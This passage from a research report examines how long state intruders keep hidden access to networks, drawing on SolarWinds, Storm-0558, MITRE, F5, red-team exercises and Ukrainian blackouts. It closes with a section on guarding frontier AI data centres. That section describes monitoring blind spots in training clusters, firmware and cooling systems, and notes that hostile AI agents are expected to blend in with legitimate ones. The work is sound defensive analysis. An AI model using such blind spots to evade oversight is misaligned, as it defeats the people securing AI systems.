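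At least two customers noticed something unusual before SolarWinds did. On 29 September 2020, the security team at Palo Alto Networks saw the company's Orion server contact an unfamiliar internet domain. Six days later the server downloaded a second program, which the company's monitoring software blocked. The team isolated the server and told SolarWinds, almost ten weeks before SolarWinds understood what had happened. TechTarget reports that SolarWinds was investigating flaws in Orion throughout this period but did not recognise any of them as SUNBURST.

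FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, found an intrusion in its own network in November 2020, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. An employee had noticed that someone had registered a second phone for two-step login on a colleague's account. The intruders had copied the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. FireEye traced the break-in to an altered update of SolarWinds' Orion software and told SolarWinds on 12 December. If FireEye installed the update soon after its release, the backdoor had been on its network for five to eight months by November.

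According to CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, some federal agencies had also seen activity that later proved to be an early sign of compromise, but the government lacked the data to connect these scattered events.

### A stolen key at Microsoft

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read American officials' email without needing a foothold in their networks. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's servers use to certify that a user has logged in, and could use it to forge proof of other people's logins. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open organisations' mailboxes as well. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims in its *Review of the Summer 2023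 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, through an alert its security staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access. The Board heard that the start date reflected the standard 30-day log retention, so access may have begun earlier. Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

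The group may have had the key for much longer than 40 days. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. No system warned staff that a key was getting old.

Nobody outside Storm-0558 knows when the group stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and in September 2023 published a likely explanation, which it later corrected. Microsoft believes the theft was probably connected to Storm-0558's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but it gave the Board no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, the group held a working key for 21 to 25 months before the first known use. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have stopped working a month before the 2021 intrusion began.

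If Storm-0558 already had its copy of the key in 2022, a search of every Microsoft computer that year would not have revealed that the group could still get in, because a stolen key leaves nothing there to find. Only replacing the key would have shut the group out. The one-month dwell time starts at the first known use of the key, so it leaves out however long the group held the key beforehand.

Microsoft believes the 2021 intrusion started at Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology firm, where Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device before Microsoft completed its purchase of the firm in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its own network. The known intrusion began about a year later, so the group may have kept its access to the device for at least that long.

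Microsoft's next known breach was shorter. Hackers working for a different state entered its corporate network in late November 2023, and Microsoft's security team detected them on 12 January 2024. The Board noted that they had gained access to highly sensitive email accounts, source code and internal systems.

Microsoft may not belong among the best-defended organisations, because the Board called its security culture inadequate and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

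### Blind spots at MITRE, F5 and Kaspersky

Intruders had access to MITRE's research network for more than three months. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack*, they got in on 31 December 2023 through two undisclosed flaws in a VPN product. Their traces match UNC5221, one of the groups behind BRICKSTORM. The flaws became public on 10 January 2024. The intruders planted another backdoor the next day and copied data out on 19 January. From mid-February to mid-March they tried and failed to move into other systems. MITRE discovered them in April.

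The intruders kept their access after the flaws became public because they already had other footholds. MITRE (2024) had taken every step the manufacturer and the US government recommended, but its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said these were "clearly not enough". The same flaws also let intruders into CISA.

According to Crumpton and Clancy's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024), the intrusion was hard to see partly because the intruders had created virtual computers directly on the hypervisor, so the administrators' management console did not list them. These hidden computers contained BRICKSTORM and could reach both the internet and the network's administrative systems. The hypervisor's manufacturer said the most effective countermeasure was a setting that checks for unauthorised code whenever the machine starts.

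MITRE eventually discovered the intruders through suspicious activity on its research network. It found no sign that they had reached its main corporate network. The intruders took 19 days to steal data and seem to have gained little in the remaining two and a half months or more, because their attempts to go further failed.

F5, whose BIG-IP products direct and protect network traffic for many large organisations, had an intruder for much longer. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, disclosed that the company had learned on 9 August 2025 of a state-backed intruder with "long-term, persistent access" to systems that included the one where it develops BIG-IP. The intruder had copied some of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix. F5 found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, and outside security researchers reviewed that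 conclusion.

F5's filing gives no entry date. People the company had briefed told Bloomberg that the break-in happened in late 2023 (republished in Insurance Journal, 2025). Bloomberg had earlier reported that F5 told customers the hackers were inside for "at least 12 months" (*Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because an investigator whose logs went back only a year would also say "at least 12 months".

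According to Bloomberg's sources, the intruders got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the guidelines F5 gives its customers. They moved to the company's virtual machines and then went almost silent for more than a year, which one source described as a common way to wait until a victim's logs expire. Expired logs also make the silence hard to verify. If the account is correct, though, the intruders kept access to a security company for over a year with little of the activity that usually gives intruders away.

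In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), security chief Christopher Burger described the company's controls as "uneven". F5 now runs EDR on the BIG-IP devices at the border of its own network and has begun offering it to customers. If other manufacturers do the same, attackers may find it harder to hide on edge devices.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has twice found spies in its own systems. In 2015 it reported that intruders had been in its network for months, using malware that stayed almost entirely in memory. Its researchers had found the malware while testing a prototype product for detecting such attacks. In 2023 they discovered spyware on employees' iPhones after noticing odd traffic on the company's Wi-Fi. The oldest traces dated from 2019, but the spyware could not survive a restart, and the attackers seem to have reinfected the phones afterwards.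 The campaign therefore lasted about four years, but any one infection may have been much shorter.

### Exercises with a known start date

Authorised tests avoid two problems with data on real intrusions, because the testers know exactly when they got in and can count the cases in which nobody caught them.

In 2023, CISA ran a test it calls SILENTSHIELD against a large federal agency without warning the agency's defenders. CISA says it aimed to imitate a state intruder and measure how long one could stay in the network. The assessment took about eight months, and the testers spent the last three helping the defenders improve.

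The team entered a separate group of servers through a web server that the agency had not patched, and the main Windows network by phishing. In the Windows network, it found powerful accounts whose passwords nobody had changed in more than eight years. It eventually controlled the accounts of the whole network, reached several of the agency's most important systems, which had no noticeable extra protection, and crossed into other federal organisations that the agency's network trusted.

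After five months the defenders still did not appear to be investigating the team's activity, so the team told them about it. CISA had made the test easier for the defenders. Once the team had met its first objectives, it switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to attract attention, and it did not delete any logs. Five months is therefore a minimum for how long the access could have lasted, because the exercise ended before the defenders caught the team.

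The defenders had several chances:

- The EDR software caught some of the team's tools, including the program from the first phishing email, but staff did not always check its alerts each day.
- A fault in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of data through the network in a single afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual.
- System administrators spent weeks looking into strange traffic without telling the security team. The testers saw them searching and moved their foothold.
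- When defenders did identify one of the tools, they wrote a rule that found similar ones but missed six other families of tools.
- The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and its analysts trusted file dates that the testers had falsified, so they misjudged when the breach had begun.

The agency also took more than two weeks to patch the web server after CISA told its contacts there about the flaw, and nobody properly investigated the affected servers.

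SILENTSHIELD is good evidence that an intruder can keep access for months in a large organisation that has EDR and a security team. It is weaker evidence about the best defenders, because this agency had old passwords, misconfigured firewalls and security staff spread across separate teams.

A single exercise also provides little evidence about the typical daily chance of detection. If that chance were constant at 2%, a team would go unnoticed for 150 days only about 5% of the time, so rates above 2% are unlikely for this agency. Even at 2%, though, the median dwell time would be only 35 days. The result is therefore compatible with a defence that usually catches intruders within weeks but by chance missed this team.

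With more exercises, the estimate would improve quickly, because tests that end without detection count as well:

daily hazard ≈ number of detections ÷ total days of undetected access

In a hypothetical set of ten exercises, each lasting up to 150 days, defenders catch four teams, on days 10, 30, 60 and 100, and never catch the other six. The teams have 200 + 900 = 1,100 days of undetected access in total, so the hazard of detection is 4 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.36% a day. If that hazard were constant, the median dwell time would be about 190 days. An analyst who saw only the four detected cases, as in incident-response data, would report a median of 45 days.

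No organisation seems to publish full red-team results. Kutscher's figure of five to seven days for Mandiant's red teams does not show how long the testers could have stayed, and his post omits the number of tests and the share in which defenders stopped the team. The figure is still useful for comparison with real intrusions. At MITRE, the intruders took data on day 19, and the defenders needed at least another 73 days to find them.

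Published exercises may also be unrepresentative. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test at a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for one, and organisations that volunteer may differ from those that don't. SILENTSHIELD is less prone to this bias because CISA can examine federal agencies without their permission. But CISA still chose which results to publish, and an exercise that defenders stopped within days would make a less instructive advisory.

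### Networks cut off from the internet

Some organisations keep their most sensitive systems off the internet, an arrangement known as an air gap. The best-known attack on such a network is Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and the security company Symantec later traced an early version to 2007. The operation was therefore about three years old when it was discovered, but its makers released several versions in that time, so any one copy may not have lasted that long.

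Stuxnet could spread on USB drives and carried its instructions with it, because its operators could not rely on sending commands to Natanz. It therefore didn't need a connection that defenders might notice, but its operators had little control over where it went. It spread to computers far outside Natanz, which led to its discovery.

Later attacks have had the same weakness. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for isolated networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. Someone has to carry a drive in and, if the intruder wants anything back, carry one out. A new rule about drives or a replaced computer can break the link without the intruder knowing. An air gap therefore makes a foothold harder to detect from network traffic, but also harder for the intruder to check, repair or replace.

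### Do experts find intruders faster, or only publish more?

These cases suggest that strong defenders can catch intruders within months, though security expertise does not guarantee it. Organisations' own staff discovered the intruders after six or seven weeks at Microsoft, three to four months at MITRE and at most eight months at FireEye. Palo Alto Networks stopped the attack within a week of the first connection it recorded. SolarWinds took 23 months and needed a warning from outside. F5, which sells security products, took about 20 months.

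The other reading is that these are the organisations that publish accounts of their breaches. Defenders who never find an intruder have nothing to report, and those who do find one can often keep quiet. F5 filed its report under a rule that requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose serious breaches, but the public learned of the intrusion 67 days after F5 did because the Justice Department approved a delay. MITRE said it was disclosing its breach in the public interest. An organisation with no investors to inform and less interest in sharing its experience might not have disclosed the breach.

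The SolarWinds campaign provides a partial check on this, because the rough number of victims is known, including any that never noticed the intrusion. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, according to TechTarget. GAO reports that several federal agencies learned of their breaches from Microsoft, some of whose cloud platforms the intruders had also compromised. A few victims may have noticed something and kept quiet. But even if ten in a hundred had found the intruders themselves, the intruders would have stayed in the other ninety networks until FireEye's discovery.

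This makes the second reading more convincing. FireEye's speed shows what an excellent defender can do, but some other victims also had large security teams, and most of these seem to have needed a warning. The comparison is imperfect because the intruders may have done less in some networks and so left less to detect.

Dwell times alone cannot show which reading is correct. If every intrusion at a strong defender had a 0.5% daily chance of discovery, the median dwell time would be 139 days. If half of the intrusions had that chance and nobody ever found the other half, the published cases would still have a median of 139 days. In 150-day exercises, defenders would catch 53% of the teams in the first situation and 26% in the second. With ten teams, they would catch about five in the first and three in the second, a gap small enough to arise by chance.

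## Can covert access be held in reserve for later sabotage?

Intruders have kept access to networks for many months and then used it for sabotage. In the best-documented case, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, 19 months after sending their first phishing emails. But there is no well-documented case of a state keeping access idle for years and then using it when a crisis required it. Such access will probably disappear before the crisis unless the intruder keeps renewing it, and the attack may fail even if the access survives.

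### Why sabotage is harder to wait for than spying

A spy benefits from access every day. In the earlier invented example of an unmonitored appliance, where the intruder has a 0.25% chance of losing access each day, a spy would have an average of 400 days to copy files and would keep the copies after losing access. A saboteur waiting for a crisis benefits only if access lasts until the attack.

If a crisis that would make sabotage worthwhile comes once in ten years on average, the chance of it coming on any given day is about 0.027%. If access has a 0.25% chance of ending each day, the chance that the crisis comes first is its share of the combined daily risk, 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.25), or about 10%. On the monitored server from the same example, where access has a 1% chance of ending each day, the chance is under 3%. Access would need a median life of almost seven years to have an even chance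 of lasting until the crisis.

The intruder can improve these odds by breaking in again. If access lasts 400 days on average and replacing it takes 100, the intruder has access on 80% of days. On the monitored server, where access lasts 100 days on average, the figure is 50%. These figures assume that the intruder notices each loss at once. Each new break-in also gives the defender another chance to detect the intruder. Still, a series of intrusions is a more reliable reserve than a single long one, and Volt Typhoon's repeated visits to the same victims fit that approach.

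It also matters whether the saboteur needs a particular target. With 200 separate footholds, each with a 10% chance of lasting until the crisis, about 20 would still work. That might be enough for a state that wants to cause disruption somewhere, but not for one that has to disable a specific site.

Sabotage in a conflict also has to work at the right moment. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that spying is much less demanding about timing. The OPM break-in had to succeed only once, and Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges at a particular time. But a commander who wants a power cut to coincide with an air raid needs it to work on the night of the raid.

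The saboteur must also reach systems whose failure matters, which often means moving from office computers to the equipment that runs a physical process. Those systems change while the saboteur waits, and a program written to damage one model of controller may do nothing to its replacement. Stolen documents don't have this problem, because they remain readable after the victim replaces its servers.

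### Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to strike

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using a cyber capability now and saving it. They call the capability a "resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular vulnerability in a particular target. It can include code, an insider or a deceptive email. Each year the owner sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the resource or wait.

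Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it alone. This differs from the usual meaning of persistence in computer security.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. The value of the resource, V, is then

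V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor, w, reduces the value of future gains. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9, so a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. V appears on both sides because a resource that survives the year is worth as much as it was before. Solving for V gives

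V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

In their main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and stealth is half of persistence. If P is 0.1, then S is 0.05. An owner who uses the resource every year, whatever the stakes, gains 3.5 on average:

V = 3.5 ÷ (1 − 0.09 + 0.045) = 3.66

An owner who waits for a six has a one-in-six chance each year of gaining 6:

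V = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09 + 0.0075) = 1.09

The patient owner, who waits for a six, does much worse because the resource will probably stop working before one comes up. If persistence (P) is 0.9, using the resource every year is worth 5.88, but waiting for a three or higher is worth 6.52, more than any other threshold. Higher persistence therefore favours waiting, while higher stealth favours early use because an owner who can expect to use the resource again has less reason to save it.

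Two changes make the example more like sabotage. S can be zero, because an attack that causes a blackout usually reveals itself. The stakes can also double at each step, from 1 to 32, as in an alternative that Axelrod and Iliev suggest, because major crises matter far more than ordinary disputes.

| Persistence (P) | Best policy in the original example | Best policy with S = 0 and stakes from 1 to 32 |
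|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always use it | Always use it |
| 0.5 | Use it at 2 or more | Use it at 8 or more |
| 0.9 | Use it at 3 or more | Use it at 16 or more |
| 1.0 | Use it at 4 or more | Use it only at 32 |

In the sabotage version of the model, saving access for the greatest crisis is the best policy only if the access has more than about a 95% chance of lasting a year. A foothold on the unmonitored appliance has a 40% chance, so its owner should strike when the stakes are 8 or more, which happens in half of all years.

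States do not seem to cut off their rivals' electricity often. One reason may be that sabotage in peacetime could provoke retaliation that outweighs the gain, whereas the die roll always gives the attacker some gain. Axelrod and Iliev accept that G(T) should include such losses. If sabotage would be a net loss in every year except one of war, the attacker should wait for war, however low persistence (P) is. With low persistence, the attacker would then have to break in more often.

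Their historical cases are a weak test of the model. They attribute the early use of Stuxnet to its low persistence, since it depended on four flaws unknown to the software makers, and Iran's hurried attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to high stakes. When China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan in 2010, the timing did not fit the model, and they conclude that China had probably acted too early. Because they estimated the stakes and probabilities after the events, the model could fit almost any outcome. The model is more useful for working out what a rational attacker would do under stated assumptions than for predicting what states will do.

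### Access and weapons wear out at different speeds

Axelrod and Iliev treat everything the attacker needs as one resource, while the political scientist Max Smeets considers the parts separately. In *A Matter of Time*, he argues that cyberweapons' ability to cause harm is temporary in a way that sets them apart from other weapons. How quickly that ability fades depends on the vulnerability, the access, the payload (the part of the program that does the damage), and the skills of the attacker and the defender.

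Smeets also thinks a cyberweapon is more like a financial option, which the holder can exercise at any time, than a resource with a fixed chance of surviving each year. Its value can drift for a long time and then crash when somebody else uses the same weapon. This pattern also fits the risk from exposure at another victim better than a constant yearly chance does.

Estimates of persistence depend heavily on whether they measure how long a vulnerability stays secret or how long an intruder stays in a network. As evidence that P can be close to 1, Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of known vulnerabilities over three years. At that rate, 98–99% stay secret each year, whereas on the earlier constant-hazard estimate only about 13% of espionage intrusions last a year.

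Both figures are imprecise, because the browser figure leaves out flaws that disappear when the maker rewrites the code, and the espionage figure covers only intrusions that somebody found. Even so, a state can probably hold a flaw in reserve for much longer than it can keep a foothold in someone else's network. The flaw might let it break in on the day of the crisis, but it would then have to learn how the target works before it could do much damage.

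Other researchers think cyberweapons are more durable than this. The conference paper *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* argues that an attacker can reuse a weapon because victims need time to detect the attack, find the flaw and fix it. *Cyber Warfare* objects that claims about fragility leave out the attacker's supporting infrastructure, through which the attacker can update parts of the weapon after planting it.

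Both objections are reasonable, but they apply poorly to access that is kept without contact. Reuse helps an attacker who has already struck once, and an update can reach the target only if the connection still works. An intruder who avoids all contact to leave no traces cannot adapt the weapon when the target changes.

### The trilemma of speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, is more sceptical about cyber sabotage in general. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that hacking resembles older forms of subversion, such as placing a spy in a factory, because it works by secretly exploiting someone else's system. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in unnoticed, learn the system and then make it do something its owner doesn't want.

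He concludes that three things an attacker wants tend to work against one another:

- **Speed** is how long the operation takes, from the start of development to the effect.
- **Intensity** is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach.
- **Control** is how much command the attacker has over the target system and the effects of the attack.

A faster operation leaves less time to study the target, which makes mistakes and early discovery more likely. A more severe attack requires deeper access, which takes longer to get and is easier to notice. An attacker can try for both high intensity and control, but Maschmeyer thinks such operations are usually too slow to help in an urgent crisis and that defenders will probably discover them first.

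Preparing in advance seems to avoid the problem of speed, but the access must then stay hidden until it is needed. Maschmeyer measures speed from when hackers begin developing an operation, whereas Bahrami and colleagues ask how soon a prepared capability can produce an effect once a leader decides to use it. An intruder who has spent three years inside a power company is slow by the first measure and may be very fast by the second.

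Jason Healey of Columbia University objected to the trilemma in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). He argued that secrecy is a fourth variable, which attackers can trade against the other three. He also thought that attacks on many victims at once could have much greater effects, and that states had shown restraint because the stakes had been low.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that secrecy is a precondition for the whole operation rather than a variable, because the attacker must keep access until the moment of the effect without alerting the victim. He accepted that states may take greater risks when the stakes are higher, but expected more ambitious attacks to make the trade-offs worse. In either case, the longer a saboteur waits, the more opportunities the victim has to notice.

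They also disagree about artificial intelligence. Maschmeyer expects new technology to change the balance between the three variables without removing the trade-offs, while Healey doubts that many defenders can afford AI that would match the attackers'. Bahrami and colleagues argue that the limits come from human operators, so automation could overcome them by preparing and running many attacks at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews arguments on both sides and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. If AI let attackers break in and learn a system within days, they would have less reason to hold access for years.

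These claims are easy to confuse because some concern access and others concern the weapon.

| Claim | Access or weapon? | What it means for access in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unused flaws can stay secret for years (Axelrod and Iliev) | Weapon | It is little guide to how long a foothold lasts |
| The ability to do harm is temporary (Smeets) | Both | The threat ends when any necessary part fails |
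| Discovery usually ends the operation (Maschmeyer) | Access | It holds only if the victim acts and finds every foothold |
| Stronger effects take longer and are harder to control (Maschmeyer) | Mostly the weapon | The preparation itself requires months of access |
| Attackers can reuse weapons before victims fix the flaw (*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*) | Weapon | It helps after the first attack |
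| Attackers can update weapons already in place (*Cyber Warfare*) | Weapon | It requires contact with the foothold |

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested his theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Two were attacks on the power grid by Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments and researchers attribute to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

Sandworm sent phishing emails to employees of Ukrainian energy companies on 12 May 2014. The hackers took about five months to get from the office computers to the control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate the equipment. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines with calls and later deleted data to slow the recovery. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

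The 19 months are counted from the first email, so the intruders were inside for somewhat less time. They were still learning how to carry out the attack, not simply waiting. Some analysts think the blackout was retaliation for the destruction of power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea in November 2015. If so, Sandworm had access ready and used it about a month after a political trigger, which would make this the closest known example of access held in reserve. Maschmeyer considers the explanation plausible but found no conclusive evidence for it.

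All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it, so the access survived. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success mainly to luck. In a summary of his argument for Lawfare, he described the steps a victim can take after discovery, such as cancelling passwords and removing malware, as relatively straightforward. But the failed clean-ups at OPM and in the VerdantBamboo case show that even a victim who responds may miss a foothold.

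The second attack came on 17 December 2016, at a substation near Kyiv. Sandworm had built more advanced malware that could in theory damage equipment by disabling the devices that protect it. The intruders had the access they needed on the day, and the malware cut the power, but the attempt to do lasting damage failed because they had made a mistake with network addresses. Staff again switched to manual control, and power returned after 75 minutes.

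Maschmeyer gives this operation a duration of 31 months. He counts from the emails of May 2014 and includes the development of both attacks, so the figure does not measure how long Sandworm was inside the second victim's network. The starting date also affects his theory, because he treats the second operation as slower and potentially more intense than the first, in line with the trilemma. If the count starts after the first blackout, the second operation took only 12 months and was faster than the first.

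One of the other three operations was an attack on Ukraine's election commission in 2014, which the hackers prepared in two to three months after the government unexpectedly called a vote. They disrupted the commission's computers, but it restored them from backups before election day. The trilemma predicts this sort of result when an attacker must meet a deadline without existing access. Maschmeyer records that victims discovered three of the five operations early and that all three still had some effect.

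Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for far longer than Sandworm did before either blackout, but US agencies exposed it before any known sabotage. Nobody can tell whether the group could have caused a blackout, because having valid passwords and a route to a control system doesn't show that an attack would work. The Ukrainian companies noticed Sandworm's intrusion and left it alone, whereas the US agencies warned victims and published Volt Typhoon's methods.

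Evidence about attacks timed to a military operation is thinner. Bahrami and colleagues write that Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela during Operation Southern Spear. They consider this a well-timed cyber operation but are unsure whether it could be repeated, and they do not say how long the attackers had held access. They judge that the cyberattacks accompanying Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were limited and that recovery from the damage was quick. Russia had chosen the date and had years of experience in Ukrainian networks, so the invasion should have been a good opportunity to use prepared access. However, Healey notes that Maschmeyer rated the Russian operations against the satellite company Viasat among the most successful.

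Another American plan, Nitro Zeus, was meant to disable Iran's air defences, communications and power grid. Maschmeyer points out that because the United States never carried it out, there is no way to know which parts would have worked. The same is true of any access that a state holds in reserve and never uses.

### The problem of proving hidden access

A state might want a rival to know about its access, so that the rival fears sabotage and backs down. This works badly because the rival can remove the access once it knows where to look. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox. Missiles don't have this problem, because an army can display them without making them less destructive.

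Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance that a rival has working access to its power grid. If the rival threatens a blackout without evidence, the government learns little, because a rival that had lost its access could make the same threat. The estimate stays at 30% if both kinds of rival are equally likely to make the threat, and rises to about 46% if a rival without access is half as likely to make it.

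Now suppose the rival proves its access by briefly switching off a substation. The government is certain of the access until it searches the network. With the same odds as in the earlier eviction example, the search has a 27% chance of missing at least one of three footholds. That is slightly below the original estimate, and the rival has probably lost the access it was trying to demonstrate.

Healey imagined Russia, still undetected in the SolarWinds victims' networks, restarting all the infected systems just after a speech by Vladimir Putin warning the United States to back down. Maschmeyer doubted that the gesture would be worth it, since Russia would probably lose the access and the intelligence it provided. A state could instead prove its access at one site to make a threat against others more believable. But the more closely the sites resemble one another, the more easily defenders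 can use what they learn at the first to search the rest.

The intruder may not know whether it could carry out the threat either, because checking a silent foothold risks exposing it. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2017 that nobody can store cyberweapons "with confidence that they will work when needed" (quoted by Bahrami and colleagues).

They also cite the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, according to which capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. That may underestimate the effect of uncertainty. A government that has found one intruder cannot be sure it has found them all, and may act more cautiously in a crisis. The public evidence of Volt Typhoon's access came from the US agencies and companies that exposed it. China has not acknowledged the access, so it has not openly used it as a threat.

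A state that intends to strike without warning does not need to prove to its rival that it has access. Secrecy preserves the chance of surprise, but a rival that does not know about the access has no reason to be deterred by it.

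## How well is frontier AI compute guarded against a hidden intruder?

Frontier AI companies probably guard their computing facilities well enough to stop most criminals, but not a determined state intruder. The public evidence for this is thin, and some of it is more than a year old. Protection also varies within a facility, and a hidden intruder would probably last much longer in the cooling equipment than on an employee's laptop.

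### Four zones with different defences

An AI data centre houses thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for training and running AI models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing environment into the machines that do the calculations, the data storage, the gateway for users and outside data, and the systems that administrators use to manage the rest. Together these form the training cluster. An intruder could hide there, in the company's ordinary network, at a supplier, or in the power and cooling systems.

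| Zone | How often it changes | How well defenders can see into it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Software often, low-level firmware rarely | Unevenly, with little monitoring of the chips themselves |
| Ordinary company network | Often | Well, because most machines can run EDR |
| Suppliers and remote maintenance | Outside the company's control | Poorly |
| Power and cooling | Rarely | Usually poorly |

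These ratings are rough judgements, because companies do not publish such details.

Guo and Tomlinson report hardware failures in training clusters every day and sometimes every hour. A repair can remove a foothold by accident, but the daily risk to any one foothold is small. If a cluster has 10,000 servers and technicians replace one a day, each server has a 0.01% daily chance of replacement, or 3.6% a year. If they replace one an hour, the yearly chance rises to 58%. Both figures would be lower if technicians fixed many failures with a restart or a new disk instead of replacing the server.

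Reinstalling a server's software removes most malware but not malicious firmware, the low-level software stored in components such as network cards and accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres because malware there can survive even a disk replacement. One defence is a hardware root of trust, a built-in component that checks software before the machine runs it.

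*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily guarded AI facilities, goes further. In the isolated areas that hold the most valuable models, machines would run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed, and staff could not write or try out code. Each accelerator would also have to prove its identity and configuration before it received data. Even a program that behaved quietly would have to pass as approved code to run. The rules for the rest of the network would be looser. AI models could run experiments there with code that no human had fully reviewed, but only in confined environments.

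Current chips do not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop.

Monitoring the cluster is also difficult. Guo and Tomlinson write that accelerators, their firmware and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring methods that work in ordinary office networks may be infeasible in AI clusters because data moves so fast. Some faulty chips also produce wrong results without any error message, so a strange result is weak evidence of an intruder.

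Responders may also hesitate to disconnect a suspicious machine because lost computing time is expensive. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed machine can halt a weeks-long training run. Companies cope with hardware faults by using software that lets the remaining machines take over the lost work. The same software makes it less disruptive to remove a server and examine it.

The monitoring described in earlier sections works best on the ordinary network, which holds email, documents and employees' computers. Staff change passwords and replace laptops, and a security team can watch most machines through EDR. However, an intruder there may find much of what they want without reaching the cluster. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the research ideas behind advanced models. These ideas are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company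 cannot isolate them in one place.

An intruder may also be hard to distinguish from the company's own software. AI developers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Guo and Tomlinson count these agents as insiders because they are autonomous. In a report on detecting AI-run attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect hostile agents to blend in with legitimate ones, a new form of living off the land.

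A human insider does not need to establish a foothold in the network. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting and monitoring, the top two of which include interviews with candidates and their references. They are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Suppliers are harder to watch because a company sees only what they deliver or connect. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. A component that arrived with a backdoor would leave no record of a break-in. Remote maintenance creates a similar blind spot, as in the VerdantBamboo case, where intruders hid on the IT provider's firewall.

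Under the SL5 draft, companies would inspect components for tampering and counterfeiting, and assess suppliers continuously. The most sensitive network would have no outside connections. A visiting technician without the highest clearance would need a constant escort, and the company would log everything the technician did. These rules would remove most of the access that maintenance firms normally have, but would also slow repairs.

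Power and cooling systems receive the least attention in public standards. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on them could interrupt a data centre's service, but leave these systems to a separate effort. The Foundation for American Innovation considers them more important when the attacker is a state. The SL5 draft's facility rules call for special power equipment, but its purpose is to stop eavesdroppers from inferring what the computers are doing from their electricity use.

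Industrial controllers usually cannot run EDR, and owners tend to keep them for many years. An intruder could therefore probably stay longer in them than elsewhere in the facility. But a cooling system does much the same thing every day, so an unfamiliar connection should stand out if anyone is recording connections. Sensors helped trace Volt Typhoon at the Littleton utility, though only after the FBI's warning.

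### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organisation, defines five security levels that are widely used as a yardstick for AI security. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts. The levels are for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

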